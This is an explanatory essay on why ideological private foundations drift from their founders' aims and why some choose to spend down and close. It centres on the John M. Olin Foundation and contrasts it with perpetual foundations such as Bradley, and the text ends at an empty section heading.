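# Mission drift and planned closure in ideological foundations

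## How foundations work and what it means for one to drift

A private foundation is a charitable organisation that holds the money of one donor, family or company, invests it, and gives part of it away each year, mostly as grants to other organisations and people, called grantees. Some founders want to fund a hospital or scholarships for their home town, while others want to change how a society is run, including its economic policy, its courts and what its universities teach. Succession matters more in these ideological foundations than in a hospital fund, because the people who inherit control may sincerely disagree with the founder's opinions. Critics say that this happened at the Ford Foundation and the Pew trusts, both of which still make grants. The John M. Olin Foundation, which paid for conservative and free-market scholarship, deliberately closed in 2005.

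### The gift, the board and the tax bargain

A founder starts a foundation by handing over money, shares or land to a new legal entity, either a nonprofit corporation or a charitable trust. The founder no longer owns this property, which becomes the foundation's endowment. A board of trustees or directors controls it. The founder usually picks the first board (relatives, business partners, the family lawyer), and after that the board fills its own vacancies. No shareholders can vote the trustees out, and unlike most charities, a foundation with an endowment doesn't have to raise money every year, so what it does depends almost entirely on who sits on the board.

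Large foundations also hire professional staff, who find and vet grantees and advise the trustees. Most small foundations have no paid staff. For *Perpetuity or Limited Lifespan*, Renz and Wolcheck (2009) surveyed family foundations on behalf of the Foundation Center, a research organization. In the population they sampled, 87 percent of foundations had no paid staff.

American tax law gives a foundation's founder generous benefits. The founder can claim the whole income tax deduction at the time of the gift, even if the money doesn't reach a grantee for fifty years. The money is also exempt from estate tax, and its investment returns are almost untaxed. Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, calculates that these benefits together can equal a public matching grant of 70 percent or more of the gift. The subsidy grows the longer the foundation holds the money, because the returns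 keep accumulating nearly tax-free.

The Tax Reform Act of 1969 required foundations to pay out a minimum amount each year. Under the rule that grew out of it, they must now spend roughly 5 percent of their investment assets annually on grants and other charitable activity. Some lawmakers had wanted to force every foundation to close within 40 years. In *Foundations can outlive their charitable missions*, the historian Thomas Adam (2026) recounts that a survey of 85 wealthy donors found such a limit would make them far less willing to create foundations. The limit did not become law.

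Five percent is low enough to let a foundation last indefinitely. A foundation with $100 million must spend about $5 million a year. If its investments earn more than that after inflation, the endowment grows in real terms and the trustees never have to spend the original gift. A foundation that works this way is called a perpetual foundation. Many trustees spend more than the law requires. In the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Trends 2025* (2024), a survey of 524 family foundations, 71 percent reported a payout rate above 5 percent, though only 54 percent of those founded before 1950 did. Galle points out that a foundation can potentially meet its minimum by moving money into a donor-advised fund, which is held at another charity and has no payout rule. About fifteen states penalise grantmaking institutions for spending too fast.

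### Who can object

If trustees fund things a dead founder would have hated, the founder's family can seldom sue. Under the traditional American rule, a donor has no standing in court to enforce the terms of a completed gift, and neither do the donor's children. The law treats the charity's duties as owed to the public, so the state attorney general enforces them.

Some states have loosened this restriction. *Protecting Donor Intent*, a fifty-state legal survey by the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association that campaigns for donors, lists three states (Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina) with statutes that let donors sue, and five more where courts have recently allowed it. Many states let the creator of a charitable trust go to court, and a few extend that right to heirs. The survey deals mainly with people who gave to universities and other working charities under a written agreement. A grandchild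 who merely dislikes a foundation's recent grants has much less evidence to bring to court.

Attorneys general have other duties, and only thirteen states had a department devoted to charities, according to a 2005 law review article that the Philanthropy Roundtable cites. Even a diligent attorney general can enforce only what the founder wrote down, which is often so broad that almost any charitable grant fits it. A dissatisfied relative can only win a seat on the board and argue, or leave, as Henry Ford II did when he resigned from the Ford Foundation's board.

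Courts can also release trustees from instructions. The doctrine of deviation lets a judge excuse a charity from a term that has come to obstruct the gift's purpose. Under *cy pres* (from a Norman French phrase, "as near as possible"), a judge can change the purpose itself when the charity can no longer carry it out, keeping as close to the original as circumstances allow. Requests to depart from a donor's terms have mixed results. Milton Hershey, the chocolate manufacturer, endowed a boarding school for orphans in 1909, and by 2024 the endowment had passed $23 billion. The school educates about 2,100 children at some $90,000 each and still runs a surplus of more than $850 million a year. In 1963 the foundation got permission to spend $50 million on a medical school, but in 1999 it failed to get permission to spend half that on training teachers for at-risk children. The law can therefore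 hold a foundation to narrowly worded terms long after they have stopped making much sense, while trustees can do more or less what they like if the terms are broad.

### Instructions, outlook and the movement

People who argue about whether a foundation has stayed true to its founder often mean different things by it. They may mean the founder's written instructions, or the founder's general outlook, which they piece together from letters, speeches and earlier gifts. Or they may care less about the founder than about the changes in ideas, law or policy that a movement of donors, scholars and organisations is working for.

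An invented case shows how a donor's written instructions, her general outlook and her movement's aims can conflict. A shipowner dies in 1960 and leaves $50 million to a foundation. Her will tells the trustees to pay for a professorship and scholarships in economics at the college in her home town. She was a free trader and chose the college because its economists were too. She also disliked taxes, trade unions and government in general, as forty years of her private gifts show. By 2000 the college's economists mostly defend tariffs. If the trustees keep paying for the professorship, they follow her written instructions. If they persuade a court to let them fund a low-tax institute instead, they follow her general outlook, although the institute hardly touches trade. The people still campaigning for free trade say they could win a close vote on a treaty if somebody paid for an alliance with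 the unions in exporting industries. That grant would do the most for the movement's aims, but she would have loathed it because of her dislike of unions.

A foundation drifts when its grants move lastingly away from donor intent or from the founder's general outlook. "Donor intent", the usual phrase in this literature, covers both the terms of the founder's will and what people infer from her life. The choice of standard matters because a critic who judges the grants by the founder's politics and a defender who judges them by her will can reach opposite verdicts and both be right.

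Real cases are messier, but in them too, following a donor's instructions can defeat the donor's purpose. La Verne Noyes, who made windmills in Chicago, left $3.5 million for college scholarships for soldiers of the First World War and their descendants, and insisted that nobody consider an applicant's race, sex, religion or politics. The endowments still follow his rules. Adam argues that the rules now defeat the openness that made the fund unusual in 1919, because more than a quarter of Americans have no ancestor who lived in the country before 1945.

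When a founder leaves no instructions, trustees have to guess what the founder wanted. For *Limited Life Foundations*, Ostrower (2009) interviewed 31 board heads and chief executives, most of them at foundations that planned to close. One, whose founder had left no guidelines, said that the board had been "governed by his likes and dislikes" and that these influenced trustees less as the years passed. Even a clear instruction leaves room for argument. A trustee at a foundation with a mandatory closing date suggested closing it and moving the assets to a new foundation under the family's control, reasoning that a founder who objected would have said so. A board member at another foundation had the same idea but dropped it as contrary to the spirit of closing.

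### How many foundations plan to close

Spend-down, also called sunsetting or spending out, is the planned spending of all a foundation's assets by a set date or event, after which it closes. Only a minority of foundations have ever chosen it. Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, argued for it in print in 1929. The fund he had set up to build schools for Black children in the segregated South closed in 1948, before the deadline he gave it.

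| Year of data | Who answered | Share planning a limited life | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | 435 foundations | 10% | Ostrower |
| 2003 | 850 foundations with staff | 8% | Ostrower |
| 2004 | 450 family foundations | 11% | Renz and Wolcheck |
| 2008 | 1,074 family foundations | 12% | Renz and Wolcheck |
| 2014 | Family foundations | 9% | National Center for Family Philanthropy |
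| 2019 | 517 family foundations | 9% | National Center for Family Philanthropy |
| 2024 | 524 family foundations | 13% | National Center for Family Philanthropy |

Dale (2025), in *More Foundations Opt for Planned Lifespans and Spend-Down Strategies*, puts the share at 9 to 12 percent around 2009 and reads the latest survey as a sign of growing interest. The rise from 9 to 13 percent may well be real, but it calls for some caution because the sampling method changed. The National Center for Family Philanthropy drew random samples for its first two surveys. In 2024 it invited the 6,000 largest family foundations in a national database, shared the link through newsletters and social media, and weighted the answers afterwards. Renz and Wolcheck had already found 12 percent in 2008, so the figure has stayed within a narrow range over four decades. All these surveys also miss the foundations that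 had already spent their money and closed.

Dale adds that more than 28 percent of family foundations were considering a limited life, but the survey's table does not support this. It shows that 28 percent had decided on perpetuity, while 26 percent said they revisit the question periodically, up from 18 percent five years earlier. The share that had made no decision fell from 45 to 32 percent. Together, these shifts are probably better evidence of a change in attitude than the four-point rise in planned closures.

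Foundations are often perpetual by default rather than by choice. In 2008, 63 percent of family foundations expected to last for ever, yet 55 percent had charters that did not address lifespan, and another 17 percent had no formal charter. Some foundations that plan to close allow themselves decades to do so. Of the 54 that gave Renz and Wolcheck a timetable, about a quarter allowed 30 years or more. The Leon Levine Foundation, which supports Jewish organisations and underserved people in the Carolinas, announced in 2025 that it would close in 50 years.

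### Why donors choose it

Protecting donor intent was the reason Ostrower's interviewees mentioned most. They had watched other foundations change hands, and several of them cited Ford as an example. They did not trust any board to think in 25 years as it did now. Some also feared what economists call agency costs, the losses when people who manage someone else's money follow their own preferences. One woman said her family made its decision because it wanted to avoid "a self-perpetuating bureaucracy".

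Founders who decide at the outset to close their foundations want to give while alive at least as much as they want to preserve their intent. Of the small group that Renz and Wolcheck asked (27 foundations), more than nine in ten wanted a greater impact in their own lifetimes and a direct hand in the spending, and 89 percent wanted to preserve their philanthropic intent. Founders who decide later more often cite family circumstances, such as children who have scattered, quarrel, or would rather start their own foundations. Urgency is the other common reason. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Is More Urgent Than Today?* (2025) describes how the Stupski Foundation, already due to close in 2029, decided to spend 76 percent of its remaining assets in a single year because of the harm it saw federal policy doing in the places it served.

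Fear of drift had little to do with the two best-known closures. The entrepreneur Chuck Feeney established the Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982, and over 38 years it gave more than $8 billion to causes ranging from the Northern Ireland peace process to Vietnam's health system. Feeney saw little reason to delay when the money could do so much good right away, and he said that giving was more fun alive than dead. In May 2025 Gates wrote that there were "too many urgent problems to solve" for him to hold on to his fortune, and that the Gates Foundation would shut permanently on December 31, 2045. The foundation expects to spend $200 billion before then. Under the earlier plan, as Dale described it, the foundation would have closed 20 years after its last surviving founder died.

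Few of the donors in these studies chose to close their foundations because they thought closing would do more for a particular cause. Ostrower, who found this striking, reports that most treated the decision as a personal preference and that over a third said it had no influence on how their foundation worked. The Whitaker Foundation was an exception. According to Stone's *Alternatives to Perpetuity*, its board concluded in 1991 that biomedical engineering would develop only if several university departments started at once, and that a 5 percent payout could barely pay for one. The foundation spent everything, about $450 million in total, and planned to close in 2006.

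An ideological founder faces a question similar to the one Whitaker's trustees asked, but must also take opponents into account. The founder has to decide whether a movement's aims are better preserved by a perpetual foundation or by one that spends its money and closes. Closing removes the risk that later trustees will turn the endowment against the cause, but it leaves the cause without that money in fights that nobody can yet foresee.

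## Why the John M. Olin Foundation chose to close

John M. Olin, who made his fortune in ammunition and chemicals, wanted his foundation's money to defend free enterprise. He expected that trustees he had never met would eventually spend it on something else, so in the 1970s he told his trustees at the time to give it all away. The people who ran the foundation, and the conservative writers who admired it, have since argued that other donors should consider doing the same.

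### How Olin came to defend free enterprise

Olin joined his father's gunpowder business in Alton, Illinois, after studying chemistry at Cornell. The firm later bought Winchester, the rifle maker, and supplied ammunition to the Allies in the Second World War. A Philanthropy Roundtable profile credits him with 24 patents, all for arms and ammunition. He set up the foundation in 1953, and for years it gave to Cornell and other causes that rich alumni usually support. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *A Gift of Freedom*, a review of John Miller's history of the foundation, describes it as also having been a secret conduit for CIA money meant to spread pro-American ideas abroad.

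Olin was a trustee of Cornell in April 1969, when Black students occupied the student union for a day and a half and walked out carrying rifles and shotguns. James Piereson, who ran the foundation day to day from 1985 until it closed, wrongly says they had machine guns, both in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down*, written about four years before the foundation closed, and in a 2025 interview. The Chronicle Review (2016) is more accurate in describing "bandoliers and rifles". Piereson is more reliable on Olin's reaction. According to him, Olin believed that students at Cornell and most other leading universities had turned against business, and hoped that they and their teachers would think better of business if they understood how free enterprise worked.

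Olin took several years to act on this. In 1973 he told the employee who coordinated his giving that he wanted to use his fortune to "preserve the system which made its accumulation possible". He then recruited staff and trustees who agreed with him, and in February 1977 he asked the board to let him step down as president in favour of William Simon, who had just left office as Treasury Secretary.

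Simon had traded bonds in New York before entering government and was an outspoken critic of big government. He hoped to build what he called a "counterintelligentsia" of scholars and writers who would argue for markets. In Givers, Doers, & Thinkers' podcast interview *James Piereson & the impact of conservative philanthropy* (2025), Piereson remembers Simon as an impatient man who hung up on people who were slow to get to the point. Simon's fame also made outsiders hesitate to attack the foundation.

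Olin also told the trustees to spend everything within their working lifetimes, which he took to mean roughly 25 years after his death. Apart from Simon, the trustees were Olin's business associates, most of them about a generation younger than he was. Sommerfeld (2001), in *‘National Review’: Sunset for Olin Fund*, reports that Olin never drafted a formal closing clause. When friends likened the plan to suicide, Piereson replied that the foundation had no choice because its donor required it. Without a written clause, however, the trustees could probably have carried on, and hardly anyone outside the board could have taken them to court. Olin was relying on their loyalty, but only for one generation, whose members he had picked himself.

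### Fear of the successors

Piereson begins his explanation of the decision with the people who would have run the foundation next. Around the start of 1977, Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board, complaining that its programmes showed little understanding of the capitalism that had paid for them. Olin reasoned that if this could happen at Ford with a family member still on the board, it could certainly happen at his own foundation after he was gone.

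Heather Higgins, president of the Randolph Foundation, made the same worry a general argument in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*, a pair of essays from 1996. She thinks that even excellent initial trustees and a carefully drafted charter will not help over a long enough period, because the ideas that shaped the founder go out of fashion, professional staff replace the family, and almost nobody has the power to hold the trustees to account. Trustees can depart from the donor's wishes in good faith. Higgins imagines a donor who wants to help inner-city schoolchildren and favours handing out condoms. Later trustees who care just as much about the children may decide that teaching abstinence helps them more, and they will still be within the foundation's stated mission.

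Her argument depends on how long a foundation lasts. Suppose that each year there is a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) that control passes for good to people who reject the founder's outlook. The chance that this has happened is about 40 percent after 25 years and about 87 percent after a century. A closing date reduces the risk by giving trustees less time to change, though it doesn't make them any more faithful.

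The introduction to the essays raises the objection that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. If the aim is the strictest possible loyalty to the donor, the donor should give everything away while alive and leave no foundation behind. Olin's limit at least had a rationale, since the foundation ran for as long as people he knew were able to work. Wampler (2015), in *James Piereson, President, Simon Foundation, Sheds Light on Sunsetting, Government Influence*, quotes Piereson as saying that because the foundation had a fixed term there was "never any temptation to depart from the mission". But it is hard to tell how much the deadline itself achieved, because people chosen by Olin, or by those he chose, ran the foundation from beginning to end and might have stayed loyal without a deadline.

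A plan to close can also fail to bind the founder's heirs. William Brady, a Milwaukee industrialist, left a foundation that paid for research in support of capitalism. It continued his giving for 15 years after his death in 1988. Joanne Florino relates in a Philanthropy Roundtable article on closing foundations that the trustees then could not agree on how to spend the remaining money. Part of the money went to a new foundation under Brady's granddaughter, which supports early learning for at-risk children rather than the defence of capitalism.

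### Rosenwald's argument

Olin took the idea of a 25-year term from Julius Rosenwald of Sears, Roebuck, who had imposed one on his own fund in 1928. Rosenwald defended it the next year in the *Atlantic Monthly* essay "Principles of Public Giving". His reasons were quite different from Olin's, and in one respect nearly the opposite.

He began with charities that had outlived their purpose. *Should Foundations Live Forever?* (Wooster, 1998) retells several of his examples, including a fund that gave students at an Oxford college half a loaf of bread a day and a farm left to retired sailors that became Manhattan real estate worth more than $30 million. Another was a trust for travellers stranded in St Louis while heading west by covered wagon. The railway made the trust unnecessary, and according to Higgins it took seven court cases over more than thirty years to change its purposes.

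Rosenwald then turned to charities whose trustees were free to act but wouldn't. He sat on the board of the University of Chicago, which had an endowment of $43 million, and found his colleagues unwilling to spend the principal even to buy books or support research. He thought that trustees of permanent funds grew more anxious to conserve the money as they aged, and that a bureaucracy would form around any fund that never ran out. He proposed that donors let trustees spend some of the capital each year, perhaps 5 to 10 percent, on top of the income, whenever they saw a good use for it.

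Rosenwald's last argument was that later generations "can be relied upon to provide for their own needs". He had said much the same a few months earlier in a *Saturday Evening Post* article, which JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* (1929) excerpted at length. He wrote there that storing up money for centuries implied a lack of confidence in people who would be "every bit as humane and enlightened" as his own contemporaries. He also disliked the thought of the great fortunes of his day being used to meddle in the nation's affairs 500 years later.

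Rosenwald wanted donors to trust the living more, including trustees, whom he wished to free from detailed instructions. Olin adopted the same deadline because he didn't trust the people who would inherit his foundation. These positions are compatible, since a donor can expect the next generation to be generous and still not want it to have his money. But Rosenwald's examples give little support to Olin's case. The historian Daniel Boorstin, whom Wooster quotes, pointed out in 1962 that the examples concerned charities with very narrow purposes, whereas the big modern foundations have purposes so general that they will never become obsolete. Olin's purpose, the defence of free enterprise, was also general in this way.

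Olin's plan did depend on Rosenwald's optimism about future donors, because once the foundation closed, somebody else would have to pay for the scholars and institutes it had supported. A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, wrote to Rosenwald in 1929 that he was less sure of future donors' generosity, as Rosenwald's grandson Peter Ascoli recounts in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*. Piereson came to share some of Lowell's doubt. In 2004, a year before the foundation closed, he wrote that the conservative foundation movement of the 1970s seemed to have "run its course", and that conservatives could quickly lose the ground they had won unless new donors appeared. Rosenwald's assumption matters more to a donor like Olin than it did to Rosenwald. A pause in funding may mean a few years of tight budgets for a university or a hospital, but a political movement's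 opponents keep raising money during the pause.

### Government and the problems of the day

Olin also expected more federal regulation, according to Philanthropy Roundtable and its separate study of his foundation, *How spend-down can work for ideological giving*. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 had put a 4 percent tax on foundations' investment income and banned most financial dealings between foundations and their donors. The Senate had also voted for the 40-year limit on foundations' lives, which Congress dropped, Wooster says, only after foundations lobbied hard against it. No new law could affect money that grantees had already received and spent.

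This reason is the weakest of Olin's in hindsight. Almost thirty years after the Act, Wooster found that Congress had not substantially revised it. The Senate's limit would have allowed existing foundations to continue until 2009, so Olin's own plan closed his foundation sooner than the limit would have.

Olin's remaining reason was urgency, which would have applied even if he had been sure of his successors and of Congress. He thought the country already faced severe problems, and that he could influence opinion on economics and public policy while those problems could still be corrected. If that effort failed, he saw little sense in a permanent foundation. The trustees therefore spent the money on the arguments of their own time and saved nothing for problems that might arise much later.

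By Piereson's rough calculation, the leading liberal foundations outspent the conservative ones by 20 or 30 to one every year. The Washington Examiner's *Money at Work* reports that in 2002 alone the Ford Foundation gave nearly $300 million to what it called social-justice grantmaking, not much less than Olin had spent on all its grants since the mid-1970s. A small foundation spending 5 percent a year could hardly compete with rivals of that size in several fields, but if it spent its capital, it could be one of the main funders of a few fields for two decades. Piereson maintains that several of the foundation's most important achievements were possible only because it spent so fast. That is hard to check because it depends on what would otherwise have happened, but the figures do show how much more closing let the foundation spend each year.

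### Following the money

According to Piereson's account, when Olin died in 1982 he left about half his estate to the foundation and the rest to his wife, on condition that whatever remained at her death would also go to the foundation. The trustees could not plan a closing date while she was alive.

| Date | Assets | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1982 | about $50 million | The first bequest arrived as a long rise in share prices began |
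| 1986 | about $105 million | Investments grew much faster than grants |
| 1993 | about $40 million | The foundation spent heavily for seven years |
| After Mrs. Olin's death in late 1993 | about $140 million | The second bequest added $100 million |
| October 2001 | about $80 million | Grants had reached some $20 million a year |
| November 2005 | none to speak of | The foundation closed |

In 2025 Piereson recalled the first bequest as $60 or $70 million, but the figure of $50 million comes from an account he wrote while he was still running the foundation. When he took over, he found the foundation giving away only $3 or $4 million a year and decided that it could easily spend $10 or $15 million. He told nobody outside the foundation, because an announcement would have brought a flood of proposals and he preferred to choose the grantees himself. Assets fell from $105 million in 1986 to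 $40 million in 1993, which fits his account. If investments earned 10 percent a year, the foundation would have had to spend about $17 million annually to produce that decline.

In December 1993, soon after the second bequest, Piereson gave the board a report, and the trustees agreed to spend everything in 10 to 15 years. If the foundation had $140 million earning 8 percent a year, for example, it could pay out $20 million at the end of each year for ten years. It would earn $11.2 million in the first year and have $131.2 million left after the payout. Its earnings would then shrink each year while the payout stayed the same, so the capital would fall faster and faster. After ten years $12.5 million would remain, and the money would run out in the eleventh.

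If the trustees had made the foundation perpetual, a 5 percent payout from its $140 million endowment would have provided $7 million a year. With the same 8 percent return and 3 percent inflation, those payments could have kept pace with inflation indefinitely. A foundation needs $400 million to pay $20 million a year at a 5 percent payout rate, so Florino's estimate that Olin gave as much as foundations three or four times its size is about right.

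The stock market helped too. If the investments had earned only 8 percent, about $46 million would have remained at the end of 2001, but the foundation had roughly $80 million that October. An average return of about 10.5 percent would account for the difference, if the foundation spent $20 million every year. Piereson remembers returns of 12 to 18 percent in the good years. At 4 percent, the same $140 million would have run out around 2002, after little more than eight years.

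The starting balance is uncertain. Miller, who was finishing his history of the foundation when he wrote about its closing for National Review in 2005, says its assets never exceeded $118 million. That conflicts with a balance of $40 million and a further $100 million arriving at once. Perhaps the second bequest came in stages, or Piereson rounded it up. With $118 million, the calculation above gives a little over eight years instead of eleven. Nobody disputes the overall account. Piereson puts total spending at close to $400 million, from two bequests totaling about $150 million.

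### How to close a foundation

Simon's death in 2000 made the foundation's end feel near, and the trustees brought the closing date forward to 2005. Piereson's account of the process is mostly practical advice, and it shows how many ordinary habits a foundation has to change once it has a closing date.

A perpetual foundation can keep most of its money in shares because it has time to wait for prices to recover after a fall, but a foundation with four years left does not, and it has usually promised much of its money already. If Olin's $80 million had been in shares, a 30 percent drop in the market would have left $56 million, less than three years' grants at its usual rate. The trustees first moved to a more even mix of shares and bonds, then put everything into bonds chosen to cover their commitments, giving up the chance of further gains so that they would know how much they could promise.

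The trustees also had to decide which grantees to keep. Piereson's rule of thumb was that an organisation that got less than 5 percent of its annual budget from Olin could probably survive without it, so the foundation planned to drop such grantees and keep funding those that depended on it more. Its warnings that funding would end had to be credible, because grantees naturally hope that it won't. Well before it closed, the foundation also grew reluctant to start new programmes, because they can take five or ten years to mature and it would not be there to see them through.

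In 2004 the trustees were to take stock and begin making larger gifts to a handful of the most effective organisations. Each gift was meant to sustain its recipient for three to five years after the closure, probably on condition that the recipient raise matching money elsewhere. The foundation would give nothing to endowments. Piereson mentions this only as a long-standing policy, but it fits the argument for closing, since an endowed Olin fund at a university would also have given people Olin never knew control of permanent money.

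Keeping staff was another difficulty, because good people leave an organisation that is about to close. Olin had kept its staff small, and the board considered bonuses for a few key employees who stayed until the end. The Earhart Foundation, which supported free-market scholars and closed in 2015, used an incentive plan and kept all its staff. Its president credited this mostly to their belief in the mission.

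Piereson worried most about what he called "windfall" gifts, large awards made just to get rid of the money. In a 1929 reply to Rosenwald in the *Atlantic*, Henry Pritchett, the president of the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, had predicted that trustees with a deadline would give too little for years and then have to give away most of the endowment in huge grants. Olin's trustees were in less danger of this than most because they had been spending heavily since the 1980s, and the $80 million they held in late 2001 was only about four years' worth of grants.

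A windfall gift can be hard to distinguish from a good late opportunity. In its final years, the Donald W. Reynolds Foundation in Las Vegas, built on a media fortune, funded projects outside its usual fields, including $30 million for the National Portrait Gallery to acquire a portrait of George Washington and build programmes around it. The foundation's president considered this freedom an advantage of closing and said the gifts reflected Reynolds's lifelong interests. Reynolds had left no written instructions against which to check that claim.

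The closing date was a little vague. Olin's trustees wanted to promise grants that would fall due after the foundation closed, and they considered setting up a trust with a small board to pay them. Piereson admitted that one might call this an extension of the foundation's life. Miller expected a few cheques to go out in 2006 and perhaps some as late as 2008.

### Donors who copied the plan

The idea spread largely through people who had worked on it at Olin. Simon was president there for 23 years while also running his own family's foundation, and the experience convinced him that his family's foundation should close too. Henry Ford II's resignation had made the same impression on him as on Olin. In 1997 he began to plan for what would happen after his death, with a new board of his seven children and three outsiders, including Piereson. He told the family, "I love my grandchildren, but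 I don't know them," and planned for all the giving to stop within his children's lifetimes.

Simon's children ran the William E. Simon Foundation for 23 years after he died. They had never hidden the plan to close it, but in 2018 they began stating in their letters to grantees that they expected to close between 2022 and 2024. From 2020 the staff sorted grantees into those due a last grant and those that still needed support, and the foundation stopped taking new proposals. It closed at the end of December 2023. A family member said the final phone calls to grantees were the hardest part.

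Reading the Philanthropy Roundtable's magazine led Daniel Searle, a Chicago donor, to rethink his foundation's purpose. It had supported what he called "people like us", meaning the Art Institute, the Botanic Garden and the universities his family had attended. In the 1990s he decided to use it to promote economic and individual liberty instead, with Olin as one of his models. He hired Kim Dennis, who had worked at Olin, to help him write down what he wanted. Dennis describes the process in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Daniel C. Searle*. She read the books he sent her, he dictated his thoughts, and they argued over drafts until they had a six-page statement, which he never changed.

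The statement gave the foundation, renamed the Searle Freedom Trust, a limited life, and it was to close in 2025. Searle wrote that he wanted to keep it "in the hands of people who understand my intentions". Besides setting a deadline, he had policy experts choose the grants, family members check the choices against his intent, and a third group of trustees look after the investments. Piereson joined this board too, so Olin, Simon and Searle are better evidence that one circle of conservative donors and advisers firmly believed in closing than that three donors reached the same conclusion independently.

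Searle's plan went further than Olin's in preparing the staff to carry on without the donor. Dennis worried that between Searle's death and the closing date, they would have to interpret his wishes without being able to ask him. She persuaded him to move money through the foundation faster than he had intended, so that the board and staff could watch him make decisions about larger grants. When he died in 2007, they had ten years of his decisions to guide them through the 18 years left before the closing date.

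## The case for permanent foundations

Olin assumed that a foundation with no closing date would eventually drift from its founder's purpose. Some defenders of permanent foundations reply that most do not, and that a founder who states a clear purpose and picks good trustees can expect them to follow it for generations. Others argue that trustees should be free to change course, because people long dead should not decide how the living use money. The first argument might have reassured a donor like Olin, but the second would have alarmed him because it defends the kind of change he feared.

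### Fleishman's defence

Joel Fleishman, a professor of law and public policy at Duke University, worked part-time from 1993 to 2003 as a senior executive at Feeney's Atlantic Philanthropies. During that time, the foundation committed to closing. Fleishman nonetheless became one of the most prominent advocates of permanent foundations, and he made his case at length in his 2017 book *Putting Wealth to Work*.

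In *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, an excerpt from the book, Fleishman argues that conservative organisations have scared founders away from permanence with a few misleading stories, above all the one about Ford. He writes that many of America's largest and most admired foundations show no sign of departing from donor intent, and that attempts to prove that others have done so have nearly always failed. Soskis (2018), in *Disrupting defaults and upending moral hierarchies in discussions of philanthropic timeframes*, a review of the book, lists Sloan, Kresge, Hewlett, Packard and Kellogg among Fleishman's examples of faithful foundations.

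Fleishman's list of loyal foundations proves that a permanent foundation can stay loyal to its donor. Because he chose the examples, the list doesn't show how often this happens. His standard is also easy to meet. He argues that the Ford Foundation could not have departed from its donors' intent because they never put any concrete intent on record. By that reasoning, a foundation is harder to accuse of drift when its founder's instructions are vague. Ideological donors mostly care about preserving their general outlook, which trustees can abandon without breaking any written term.

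Fleishman also fears what society would lose if donors stopped endowing foundations. He borrows a phrase from Paul Ylvisaker, who ran the Ford Foundation's urban grants and called foundation money America's "passing gear", the extra power a driver needs to overtake. The Philanthropist's *Book Review* (2019) summarises the book as arguing that permanent foundations are the investment banks of the charitable world. The biggest social problems outlast any one lifetime, and grantmakers need generations of trial and error to learn what works.

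Soskis doubts that donors are giving up on permanence as fast as Fleishman thinks. In a 2016 survey of 200 foundation chief executives, only 16 percent saw a lot of promise in limited lifespans. Newer donors are somewhat more interested in them, however. In a 2015 study of 341 family foundations, 3 percent of those established before 1970 planned to spend down, against 19 percent of those formed between 2010 and 2014. Soskis also thinks Fleishman never properly answers Rosenwald's point that later generations will have fortunes of their own to give.

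Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* considers the argument that foundations can run long experiments that politicians lack the patience for. This may be a good reason for a foundation to outlive election cycles, or even its founders, but it doesn't follow that it should be permanent. Joanne Florino, who also once worked at Atlantic, points out in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Short Donation Spans* (2018) that Atlantic's largest late grants went to very long projects, including a 20-year fellowship programme and a Cornell campus in New York City due for completion in 2037.

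Another former Atlantic employee, commenting on Soskis's review, gives Fleishman better support. This person joined in 2005 believing in the plan to close, and still thinks it suited narrow goals, such as ending the death penalty for people under 18. But on vaguer problems, the former employee says, staff turnover and changes of direction wasted years the foundation couldn't get back, and the need to dispose of large sums led to some weak grants at the end. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates a real advantage of permanence, which is that trustees have time to correct their mistakes.

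### The Bradley Foundation

The Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation in Milwaukee held views similar to Olin's but kept its endowment. The Bradley brothers built the Allen-Bradley Company, a maker of electrical and electronic equipment, and the company's charitable foundation dates from 1942. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Lynde and Harry Bradley* records that grants to policy groups became more frequent in the 1960s and 1970s, but that most of the money still went to local causes such as a medical school and a hospital.

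In 1985 Rockwell International bought Allen-Bradley for $1.65 billion. The foundation's share of the proceeds raised its assets from $14 million to almost $300 million. Its board, which included several former Allen-Bradley managers, decided to widen its mission. According to InfluenceWatch, it hired Michael Joyce away from Olin to run the enlarged foundation. Bruce Murphy, writing for Urban Milwaukee, cites an estimate that only 2.5 percent of the old company foundation's giving had gone to public affairs of any kind. By 1990 the share was 60 percent.

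Joyce stayed for 15 years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Reinventing Philanthropy on the Right* (2001) reports that he drew the most attention for grants that prepared the way for Milwaukee's school voucher programme, in which the state helps needy parents send their children to private schools. Terrence Scanlon, who ran a conservative research group that studies charities, told the Chronicle that neither Milwaukee nor Cleveland would have had such a programme without Bradley. Scanlon was an ally and surely overstates Bradley's role, since legislators had to pass the laws. But both liberal and conservative nonprofit leaders agreed that Bradley, Olin and the Sarah Scaife Foundation had far more influence than their combined $85 million a year would suggest. They attributed this to the foundations' habit of supporting the same organisations year after year, often with money for general running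 costs.

Bradley has had four decades to drift and still funds conservative causes. In *Past Grant Activity*, it says its mission is to "restore, strengthen, and protect the principles and institutions of American exceptionalism". Grantable's summary of its tax return, *The Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation Inc* (2026), reports that it gave away $56.5 million in 361 grants in 2024. Granted AI's *Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation Inc* puts its assets at $993.4 million but doesn't date the figure. If the two numbers come from about the same year, the payout rate is a little under 6 percent. The foundation says in *Announces local, state giving totaled $13 million in 2025* that it has granted more than $1.4 billion since 1985 and still supports urban education in Wisconsin.

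Whether Bradley has been faithful depends on the comparison. The foundation's politics match the outlook of Harry Bradley, a staunch conservative. But the rise from 2.5 to 60 percent was an abrupt change from the company foundation's earlier grants, and it came after both brothers had died. If a board had made an equally large shift from hospitals and colleges to left-wing policy groups, conservative critics would probably have called it drift.

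One foundation's survival is also weak evidence about the risk. Even at the invented 2 percent yearly risk used earlier, about 45 in every 100 foundations would still be run by loyal people after 40 years. Bradley could be one of the 45, or its board could have found a way to make the risk much smaller.

### What safeguards can and cannot prevent

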